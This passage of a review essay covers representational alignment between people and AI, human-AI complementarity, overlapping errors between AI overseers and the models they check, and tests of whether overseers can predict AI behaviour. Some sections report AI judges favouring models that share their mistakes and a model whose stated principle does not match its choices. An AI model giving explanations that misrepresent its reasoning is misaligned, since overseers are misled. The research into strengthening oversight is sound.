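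The framework also separates three aims: measuring existing alignment, mapping two systems into a shared space to compare them in detail, and increasing alignment by changing one of the systems. The third aim has attracted interest partly because better performance doesn't ensure alignment. In research the framework paper reviews, networks that recognise objects more accurately often match human similarity judgements less well.

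### Retraining vision models on human judgements

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the mismatch to broad categories. Ordinary image models usually represent two breeds of dog as similar, but do worse at capturing broader relations, such as that between a dog and a fish, which look different but are both animals. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit because their photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

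The researchers had far too few human judgements to retrain a large model directly, so they went through a "teacher":

1. They adjusted the representations of one large image model to fit the odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were about them. The teacher then predicted 61.7 per cent of new choices. The most that any model could be expected to get right was about 67 per cent, because people don't always agree.
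2. They had the teacher sort a large collection of photographs into clusters, and drew triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. They trained other image models to reproduce the teacher's similarities for these triplets, with a penalty for moving too far from what they had already learned.

To test the results, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as the majority of participants. The last column shows how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

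| Type of triplet | Models before | Models after | One person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Objects within the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Objects on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The biggest gains came in the first row, as the researchers had predicted. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On these broad triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from near zero to about 0.5 after retraining.

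The new judgements resemble the ones used for training, so gains on other tasks are stronger evidence of improvement. The researchers gave four models one labelled example per category in ten collections of images, and retraining improved the results in 32 of the 40 cases. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. These tests compared each model only with itself before retraining, so part of the gain could come from learning from a strong teacher of any kind. A follow-up on similarity judgements used a better control, comparing a retrained model with one that had not learned the human structure. When the two models disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the retrained one.

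Nobody in these experiments supervised a model. The results show that human similarity structure can make a network more accurate, but not whether an overseer would find that network easier to predict or correct. They also leave open whether a network that groups things as people do will make the same mistakes as the person checking it.

### Learning well without human-like representations

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked when alignment helps a network learn from a few examples. Their theory imagines Alice teaching Bob about an object that only she can see. She can tell him only whether it is closer to one familiar object or another, and he interprets her answers using his own representations. If the two of them disagree on a proportion ε of such comparisons, each answer gives Bob this much information, measured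 in bits:

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If Alice and Bob agree on every comparison, each of her answers gives Bob one bit of information. If they disagree on 10 per cent of comparisons, each answer gives him 0.53 bits, so he needs at least 1.9 times as many answers. At 50 per cent, he learns nothing. At 90 per cent, each answer gives him 0.53 bits again, because he can assume that Alice's answers are reversed. The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship between the level of agreement and how easily Bob learns.

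Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this shape in 491 image models, using over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most aligned models learned best from few examples, but the least aligned did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar on sketches of familiar objects. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models identified 48 per cent of the sketches, compared with 27 per cent for the five closest to average alignment and 38 per cent for the five least aligned.

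The experiment matches the theory only loosely. In the theory, learning is worst at 50 per cent disagreement, and models that disagree more than that have reversed representations. In the experiment, the researchers measured how far each model was from the average model, so the "least aligned" models were only those that scored lower than the others. The BEiT family of networks had very low alignment but learned very well, so the better learning at the low end of alignment may be partly due to the design of particular models. Alignment also predicted learning less well for images unlike those used to measure it, especially handwritten digits.

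The finding still matters for oversight, because it shows that a network can be competent without having human-like representations. When a network learns quickly from an overseer's examples, she can't tell from that alone whether it groups objects much as she does or in some way she would never guess.

### Language models and representations they can put into words

There is less evidence of this kind about language models. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues gave their new odd-one-out test to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images. These did about as well as the better ordinary image models, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the retrained ones. Both are now old models, but the result suggests that learning from huge amounts of human writing was not enough to produce human similarity judgements about pictures.

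A newer line of research looks for the representations that a model can express in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the model's activations would make it more likely to produce that word now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They could then describe the model's state at any moment by listing the words it was most disposed to produce, including words that never appeared in its answer.

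For example, researchers gave the model a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the model's activations, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the model was using the representation.

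These verbal components made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the item's verbal component with another item's put that other item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest of the representation instead, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent.

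However, the representations a model can report do not always control its behaviour. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages in different languages. In another test, the model wrapped lines of text at the right width, although no number for that width appeared among the words it was disposed to say. An overseer reading those words would have learned something about the model's reasoning but very little about how it would lay out the text.

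The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and incomplete. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own systems. The study also didn't compare the model's concepts with people's. An employer might find the word "competence" in a hiring model's activations even though the model applies it to whoever resembles the current staff.

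### From similar geometry to compatible representations

Some evidence connects representational alignment with understanding. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe brain-scanning experiments in which a listener's brain activity came to resemble the speaker's only when the listener understood the speech. They also argue that a system's representations limit what it can easily learn to do. But they conclude that aligned representations are neither necessary for aligned behaviour nor enough to guarantee it, and the inference from one to the other can fail at several points.

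Measured alignment depends on the choice of measure. In one thought experiment, a system devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to shape and 1 per cent to colour, and a second system reverses the proportions. Regression, which tests whether one system's activity can be predicted from the other's, would treat the two as identical because both contain the same information. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would call them very dissimilar. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) would be about 0.02 if shape and colour vary independently and all the neurons respond equally strongly. All three results are correct, because regression tests what information is present, while RSA and CKA mostly reflect the signals that account for the largest share of the activity. A small part of a representation can still have a large effect on what a system says, as Claude's verbal components show.

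Some measures agree closely. Across Sucholutsky and Griffiths's 491 models, scores based on rank correlation and scores based on triplets had a correlation of 0.99. But even scores that are all called CKA can differ considerably, because researchers estimate CKA in several ways.

The choice of test items matters as much as the choice of measure. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture can look well aligned with people who rely on shape. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow might also have looked well aligned with people if every wolf in the test images stood in snow. Two systems can also match each other while both misrepresent the world. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), which studies networks that learn to communicate about images, therefore measures separately how well two networks match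 each other and how well each matches the images.

How well a network matches people also depends on which people it is compared with. In the test with 473 participants, the average person agreed with the majority on only 62 per cent of the broad triplets. A network can therefore match the majority better than most people do and still differ from its own overseer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that averaged judgements may not represent any of the individuals behind them. Culture also makes a difference. When researchers asked 39 groups in 15 countries to reproduce simple rhythms, every group favoured some rhythms with simple ratios, but how strongly they favoured each one varied a lot from place to place.

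Even one person's judgements of similarity change with her task. A warehouse safety officer might group a lithium battery with paint thinner because both can catch fire, though at home she would put it with the torch it powers. The retrained image models did not account for context. If one of them sorted stock for her, it could create a hazard by grouping items the way people typically do at home.

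Finally, a representation is only the input to a decision, so systems with the same representations can behave differently. Suppose the software in two cars represents dog, wolf, cat and car with identical distances between them, so that every measure gives both a perfect score. One car brakes for all animals, and the other brakes only for those larger than a cat. A driver used to the first car will wrongly expect the second to brake for a cat. Systems can also behave identically while working differently, as when two sorting programs use completely different methods but always produce the same list. For the driver's purposes, a car that brakes whenever she expects it to is more compatible than one that doesn't, even if its representational distances are very different from hers.

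### Evidence that would support the inference

To argue from alignment to compatibility, a researcher would have to close these gaps for a particular overseer and task. For the car, the test images should come from the roads where it will drive and include cases that distinguish between possible explanations, such as a dog-shaped bin or a cat half hidden by a parked van. Researchers can search for "controversial" images, on which two models disagree most, and show those to people. Some of the images should be of kinds not used in any retraining. The drivers who will supervise the car should judge the images with driving in mind. Each driver should judge some triplets twice, because a network can't be expected to match her more closely than she matches herself. The result should also hold under more than one measure.

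That would establish that the driver and the car group things alike where it matters. To show that the car also uses those groupings, the researchers would need an intervention like the one that turned a spider into an ant. If they move the representation of a cat towards that of a bin and the car stops braking for cats, the grouping affects what the car does. The last step is a behavioural test of whether the driver can predict what the car will do, including when she corrects it. If she can, that is direct evidence of compatibility in the cases tested, and the geometry is useful mainly as a reason to expect the same in untested cases.

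## Whether shared representations conflict with complementarity

If a driver represented the road exactly as her car did, she could predict its every move, but she would also miss whatever it missed. The same worry applies to any overseer. Complementarity means that a human-AI pair performs better than either the human or the AI alone, and it seems to depend on the two being different. One can therefore argue that sharing representations does harm:

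1. A pair can beat its better member only if the two make mistakes on different cases.
2. They make different mistakes because they represent the task differently.
3. Aligning their representations removes the difference.
4. So the requirement undermines the benefit of having a pair.

### How overlapping mistakes limit a pair

Suppose an overseer and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 80 right. How much they can gain from each other depends on how many questions they both get wrong:

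| | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Only the overseer right | 16 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| AI's mistakes that the overseer gets right | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Most the pair could get right | 96 | 84 |

If the overseer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, she is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In the second column she is just as accurate overall, but she can correct only a fifth of the AI's mistakes. Testing the overseer and the AI separately would not reveal this difference.

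To reach the totals in the last row, someone would have to pick the right answer every time the two disagreed. Tossing a coin would give 80 in both columns, which is no better than either alone. So to do better than either member alone, a pair needs different mistakes and a way to tell whose answer to use.

The first premise applies only when the pair's answer is one of the two that its members would have given separately. This is the case when an overseer accepts or rejects finished outputs, but people and AI systems can also produce something together that neither could produce alone.

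Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much the mistakes of people and Anthropic's Sonnet overlapped on 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The human answers were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet's 65.3 per cent. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human answers were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 62.5 per cent expected if the mistakes had been independent. Even so, choosing the right answer whenever either the people or Sonnet gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent.

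In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini outperformed people by 19 percentage points, and on only 8.9 per cent of questions were people right and the model wrong. Combining their answers according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The researchers had chosen tasks that were difficult for models, so the room for improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

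### Where different mistakes come from

An experiment with noisy photographs supports the second premise. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five neural networks sort the photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. It estimated a correlation in confidence of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

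Pairs of one person and one network were often more accurate than pairs of two people or two networks. A network could be less accurate than a person and still be a more useful partner for her than a second person. But this was true only when the person and the network were similarly accurate, and the model predicts some limit on the difference in accuracy even when their judgements are completely uncorrelated. The study doesn't measure complementarity in the sense used here, which requires a pair to be more accurate than its better member, because it compares mixed pairs with matched pairs.

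Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent as possible of human judgement. They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building models that process information as people do. Retraining a network on human similarity judgements could therefore make it classify more accurately but make its advice less useful to people, if its remaining mistakes were ones people also make.

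However, the argument depends on using "representation" in two senses. In the broad sense, a representation is any internal state that guides behaviour, so a doctor who has examined a patient has a different representation from software that has only the laboratory results. The second premise is hard to deny in this sense, except for random slips, but compatibility doesn't require removing that difference.

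In the narrow sense, which concerns only how a system groups items, aligning representations could remove some useful differences. But then the second premise is too strong, because systems can group items identically and still behave differently, as the two cars that braked for different animals did. The argument is therefore a reason not to make person and machine alike in every respect, but it isn't an objection to the narrower requirement of compatibility.

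People's judgements can also become more like an AI's without anyone intending it. In one part of their study, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification but no indication of how confident Sonnet was. With this help, people were right on only 20.6 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, down from 36.7 per cent. On the questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, so anyone looking only at that figure would have missed that people were correcting far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

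When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list seldom found the right one, doing so 11 per cent of the time on a set of questions about lying. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop in success. The pattern still suggests that giving people the AI's answers can make their judgments less independent, even if they learn nothing about how the AI represents the task.

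### What happens when people and AI work together

The most-cited evidence on complementarity is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs performed better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, by 0.23. These figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

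Two later analyses revisit this result. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to rely on the AI. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Even with feedback, one of Marvin's users needed more than 30 trials to learn Marvin's error boundary. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers according to whether participants had received such feedback.

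Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their own work with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. AI agents now find the papers and extract the numbers, and repeat this as new research appears. The table compares pairs with their better member, so a negative number means that the pair did worse:

| Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
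| --- | --- | --- |
| All, 2024 analysis | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback (reanalysis) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback (reanalysis) | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
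| Generative AI, 2026 analysis | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Results vary widely around the averages. In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, people alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, an AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help 90 per cent. When the same experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone, the AI scored 73 per cent, and people with its help scored 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

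The reanalysis offers encouraging but weak evidence. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none of the experiments varied feedback alone. The result for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

The 2026 analysis makes it harder to dismiss the losses as a problem with old AI systems. But only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

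None of these analyses measured how similar the people's representations were to the AI's. A loss could mean that the representations were too similar, or that people knew too little about the AI to use it well. The feedback result points towards the second explanation, because people can learn from feedback where the AI goes wrong without their representations becoming more like the AI's.

A human-AI pair that does worse than the AI alone may still be worth having where law or safety requires a human decision. Meaningful human control may justify some loss of accuracy. It still matters how much their mistakes overlap, because a person who is wrong whenever the AI is wrong can't correct it.

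### Models that make the same mistakes

One way to save human effort is to have a second AI check the first. This works only if the second doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied such overlaps, starting from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

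Agreement here is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would have if their mistakes were independent. For the overseer and the AI in the first table, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Observed agreement is also 0.68 when their mistakes are independent, so k is 0. It is 0.92 when their mistakes overlap, so k is 0.75. Goel's group refined the measure by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities that models give to each answer.

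They then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

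Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. The evidence is correlational and comes mainly from multiple-choice questions and older models, but Shi and colleagues found something similar with newer ones. Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's.

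A less capable supervisor can still be useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones that had specialised in a task. The stronger models improved most on tasks where they had originally differed most from their supervisors. They were right on 42 per cent of the questions that the weak supervisor had answered correctly but a strong model trained on the correct answers had got wrong. They had evidently learned something from their supervisors that training on correct answers had not brought out.

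### Sharing knowledge of limits

Defenders of the requirement can answer that a person and an AI need to share only information about each other, such as who does what, where each is likely to fail and how confident each is. They can still represent the task differently, as members of a group with a transactive memory do. A doctor can think about patients differently from how her software represents them, but she needs to know that it is unreliable on elderly patients.

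The experiment with noisy photographs supports this. On the noisiest photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6 per cent of the time when the statistical model used only their answers. Adding both members' confidence and information about the mistakes each tended to make raised this to 74.8 per cent, although the person and the network still processed the photographs in their own ways. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that pairs did better when they divided the work, a result the researchers describe as exploratory. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that people notice and use an AI's advice more when its expertise complements their own.

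However, in the photograph experiment a program combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whom to believe. People may use the same information less effectively. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. But when people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate reliance. It may therefore be better to let a person form her own judgement from the evidence and combine it with the AI's afterwards.

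Sharing confidence also fails when confidence predicts mistakes poorly. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. For each combination, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the two. In the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

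Knowing an AI's limits also depends on some shared knowledge of the task. Workers could learn that Marvin failed on small circles because they already knew what small circles were. If an AI fails on a group of cases that no human category describes, its overseer can't use even a complete account of its limits. If Vaccaro's group is right about the bird experiment, skill at a task also helps people judge when to trust the AI.

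The reply fails most clearly when the overseer can't judge an answer without the AI's concepts. Suppose a chess program advises a player to give up a bishop for an advantage that appears only thirty moves later. She knows the program is much stronger than she is, so she follows its advice. She has understood their roles and limits correctly, but she isn't checking the advice, and if it is one of the program's rare mistakes, she will make it too.

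People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced. For example, someone who can't write a program can still run it on cases where she knows the right result. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI could help people make such checks by supplying evidence, tests or smaller questions, though their experiments did not test whether this works for answers beyond people's own abilities. But a chess player who wants to understand a sacrifice without playing out every variation needs to learn the idea behind it.

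### Learning the machine's concepts

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, may have ideas of this kind. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from it that seemed to go beyond human knowledge. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, and all four got better at solving such positions.

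This kind of sharing adds to what a person knows without taking anything away from the AI. In the first column of the table at the start, the AI alone was right on 16 questions. Suppose the overseer learns enough of its concepts to answer 10 of them and forgets nothing. She now gets 90 right and can still correct 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes. The pair can still get at most 96 right, so its possible gain over its better member falls from 16 to 6, but only because she has improved. If she had replaced her own concepts with the AI's, she would still get 80 right but could correct none of its mistakes. The third premise does not distinguish adding a representation from replacing one.

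The grandmasters' results don't show which of these happened. Solving the positions is evidence that they learned AlphaZero's ideas, but not that they could recognise when AlphaZero was wrong or that they kept noticing what it missed. They were also among the best players in the world, studying a game with fixed rules, whereas most overseers have less expertise and less time.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. It would give both sides one dependable signal and leave the rest of their representations as they were.

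As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples show a person directing a machine rather than learning one of its concepts. A word for one of the machine's concepts could be more valuable to an overseer, because it might name a group of cases on which an AI fails and which no existing category describes. But a new word could also mislead her if she and the AI applied it to different cases, as "competence" misled the employer with the hiring software.

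## How to check that compatible representations are present

The employer and the hiring software could have used "competence" in different senses for years without anyone noticing. To find such a mismatch before it does harm, someone has to test the particular person with the particular system. A formal check can establish that a display gives enough information, a similarity score can establish that two systems group items alike, and the Helper and Worker puzzle can establish that a pair can build common ground. But an overseer could still be wrong about what her own system will do next. Researchers therefore also study what people say about a system, what they can predict, what they notice while it runs, and how the person and system behave together.

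### What overseers say

In an interview, a researcher asks the overseer how the system works and where it fails, then counts how many facts from a prepared list the overseer gets right and how many false beliefs she expresses. In teach-back, the overseer explains the system as if training a new colleague, and the researcher scores the lesson the same way. For a concept map, the overseer writes down the system's parts and draws labelled links between them. The researcher scores the map by its overlap with an expert's map, much as Lim and Klein scored soldiers' networks.

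Interview questions can prompt people to invent beliefs on the spot, teach-back favours fluent speakers, and comparing someone's map with an expert's is only as reliable as the expert's map. All three methods can also fail to reveal that knowledge is inert, as with the pilots who could describe the automatic throttle but not apply what they knew to an abandoned takeoff.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to find out what people think about AI systems. It found that the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did, especially in research on driver assistance and explainable AI. Some studies tested whether people understood a specific system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants.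 A lay theory may be an analogy or treat the AI as a kind of person, and neither fits the usual division between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately. For oversight, only testing people's understanding of a specific system is directly useful, because an overseer can have sensible ideas about AI in general and be wrong about the agent she supervises.

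### What overseers can predict

In a prediction test, the overseer sees a new case and predicts what the system will do. Her score is the share of cases she gets right. Counterfactual simulatability applies this test to explanations. The overseer sees a system's answer and its explanation, then predicts its answer to a related question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model's explanation for why dolphins swim is that all aquatic animals do. The user will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled her, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

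*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asks people to use a model's explanation to predict its answers to other questions, and lets them say they can't tell. It scores the explanation on generality, which is how far it helps people make these predictions, and on precision, which is whether the predictions are right. A vague explanation might mislead nobody because people can't predict anything from it.

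Later studies also measure how well people predict without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the same predictor answer twice, first without it and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the most that was possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

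The study tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. The models' explanations of their own answers produced normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

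The predictors in that study were five other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. The gains here are in percentage points:

| Who made the predictions | Whose answers they predicted | Gain from explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five language models (Mayne and colleagues) | 18 language models | 4 to 11 |
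| Weaker language model (Hong and Roth) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 | about 31 |
| Stronger language model (Hong and Roth) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 | about 15 |
| 28 people (Hong and Roth) | GPT-4 | 2 |

People's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. The study was small, but its results give reason not to use a language model as a substitute for the overseer. The language model's predictions matched people's on only about 60 per cent of the questions they answered, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

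Language models can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier got half of the texts wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. With no explanations or examples, a language model scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, which means it shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Replacing the labels with codes such as "Class_1" was meant to prevent this shortcut, but the highest-scoring "explanation" then only revealed which label each code stood for, not how the classifier decides.

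An overseer can take a similar shortcut by predicting what a sensible person would do. She will be right whenever the system behaves sensibly, so a fair test needs many cases in which it doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find them. The paper's software looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and runs the model again, usually 30 times for each version. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

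Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activations and asked it to predict the effects of such edits. None of the tools improved its predictions, even though all three had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks. Access to a system's internals therefore can't replace a prediction test. Nobody can foresee the exact wording of a summary or a piece of code, so the questions in a prediction test have to be about features that matter, such as whether the agent will change a particular file.

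### What overseers notice

An operator may know what every mode does and still lose track of which one is active. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, tests for this. An experimenter pauses a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the percentage of answers that match the simulator's record. At Strasbourg, asking the crew how fast they were descending might have revealed their mistake while they still had time to correct it.

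SAGAT partly measures memory. An operator who doesn't remember a number but knows where to find it will score badly, even though she may be working safely. Operators can also learn from the questions what to watch for. Another technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times the answers, but answering the questions takes some of the operator's attention away from the work.

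### What the pair does

Researchers can use logs of real work to check whether the two parties' expectations fit together in practice. They can count repairs, conflicts (in which one party resists or undoes what the other did) and failed handovers (in which one party gives up a task that the other doesn't take on). They can report these counts as rates, such as repairs per hundred tasks, and can also measure the time between a handover and the first correct action.

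A low rate may mean that the overseer understands the agent well or, as in the puzzle study, that she has given up asking. A failed handover on a straight road may not appear in the log. Measuring rare failures also takes a lot of data. After 100 handovers without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

### Checks during operation

Software could look for mismatches while the work is going on. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021), Sangwon Seo and colleagues proposed a program that uses Bayesian inference to work out from people's actions what each team member probably believes about the task, and looks for beliefs that don't match.

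The same reasoning would work for the overseer of a coding agent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she wrongly believes the agent has paused. She then edits a file that it is working on. If she would do this 60 per cent of the time when she thought it had paused, and 10 per cent of the time when she knew it was running, the probability of a false belief rises to 40 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

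A second edit of this kind raises it to 80 per cent, which would justify a message telling her that the agent is still running.

In two simulated scenarios based on heart surgery, Seo's program detected more than 75 per cent of the mismatches. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter a lot when mismatches are rare. If 5 per cent of moments involved a mismatch, and the program caught 75 per cent of those but raised an alarm at 10 per cent of the other moments, about seven in ten alarms would be false. The method also requires a good model of how people act on each possible belief, which is easier to write for a simulated team than for a real one.

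Conversation provides another source of evidence. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four discrepancies between teammates:

- **Contradiction:** one believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- **Omission:** one lacks a belief that the other holds.
- **False belief:** someone believes something that conflicts with the known facts.
- **Unsupported belief:** someone believes something that nothing confirms or contradicts.

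Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which a Spotter had descriptions of the targets and a Photographer had the better binoculars. A language model read the transcripts and found 1,447 discrepancies, most of them omissions. A pair's average number of discrepancies in the first three rounds had a correlation of 0.56 with its number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this correlation may only reflect stable differences between pairs, some of which had many discrepancies in every round.

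The paper gives no figure for the detector's accuracy, which that correlation does not measure. It says that the language model tracks beliefs as well as human annotators do, but for this it cites separate work still under review. To check discrepancies against performance, the paper compares only two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5. Counting omissions also measures similarity more than compatibility, so an alarm for every omission would often interrupt good teamwork.

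### Whether the terms explain anything

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure anything real. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" are folk models, which replace one label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon into parts that can be examined. If investigators infer from a crash that the crew had lost situation awareness, and then say this loss caused the crash, no evidence could prove them wrong.

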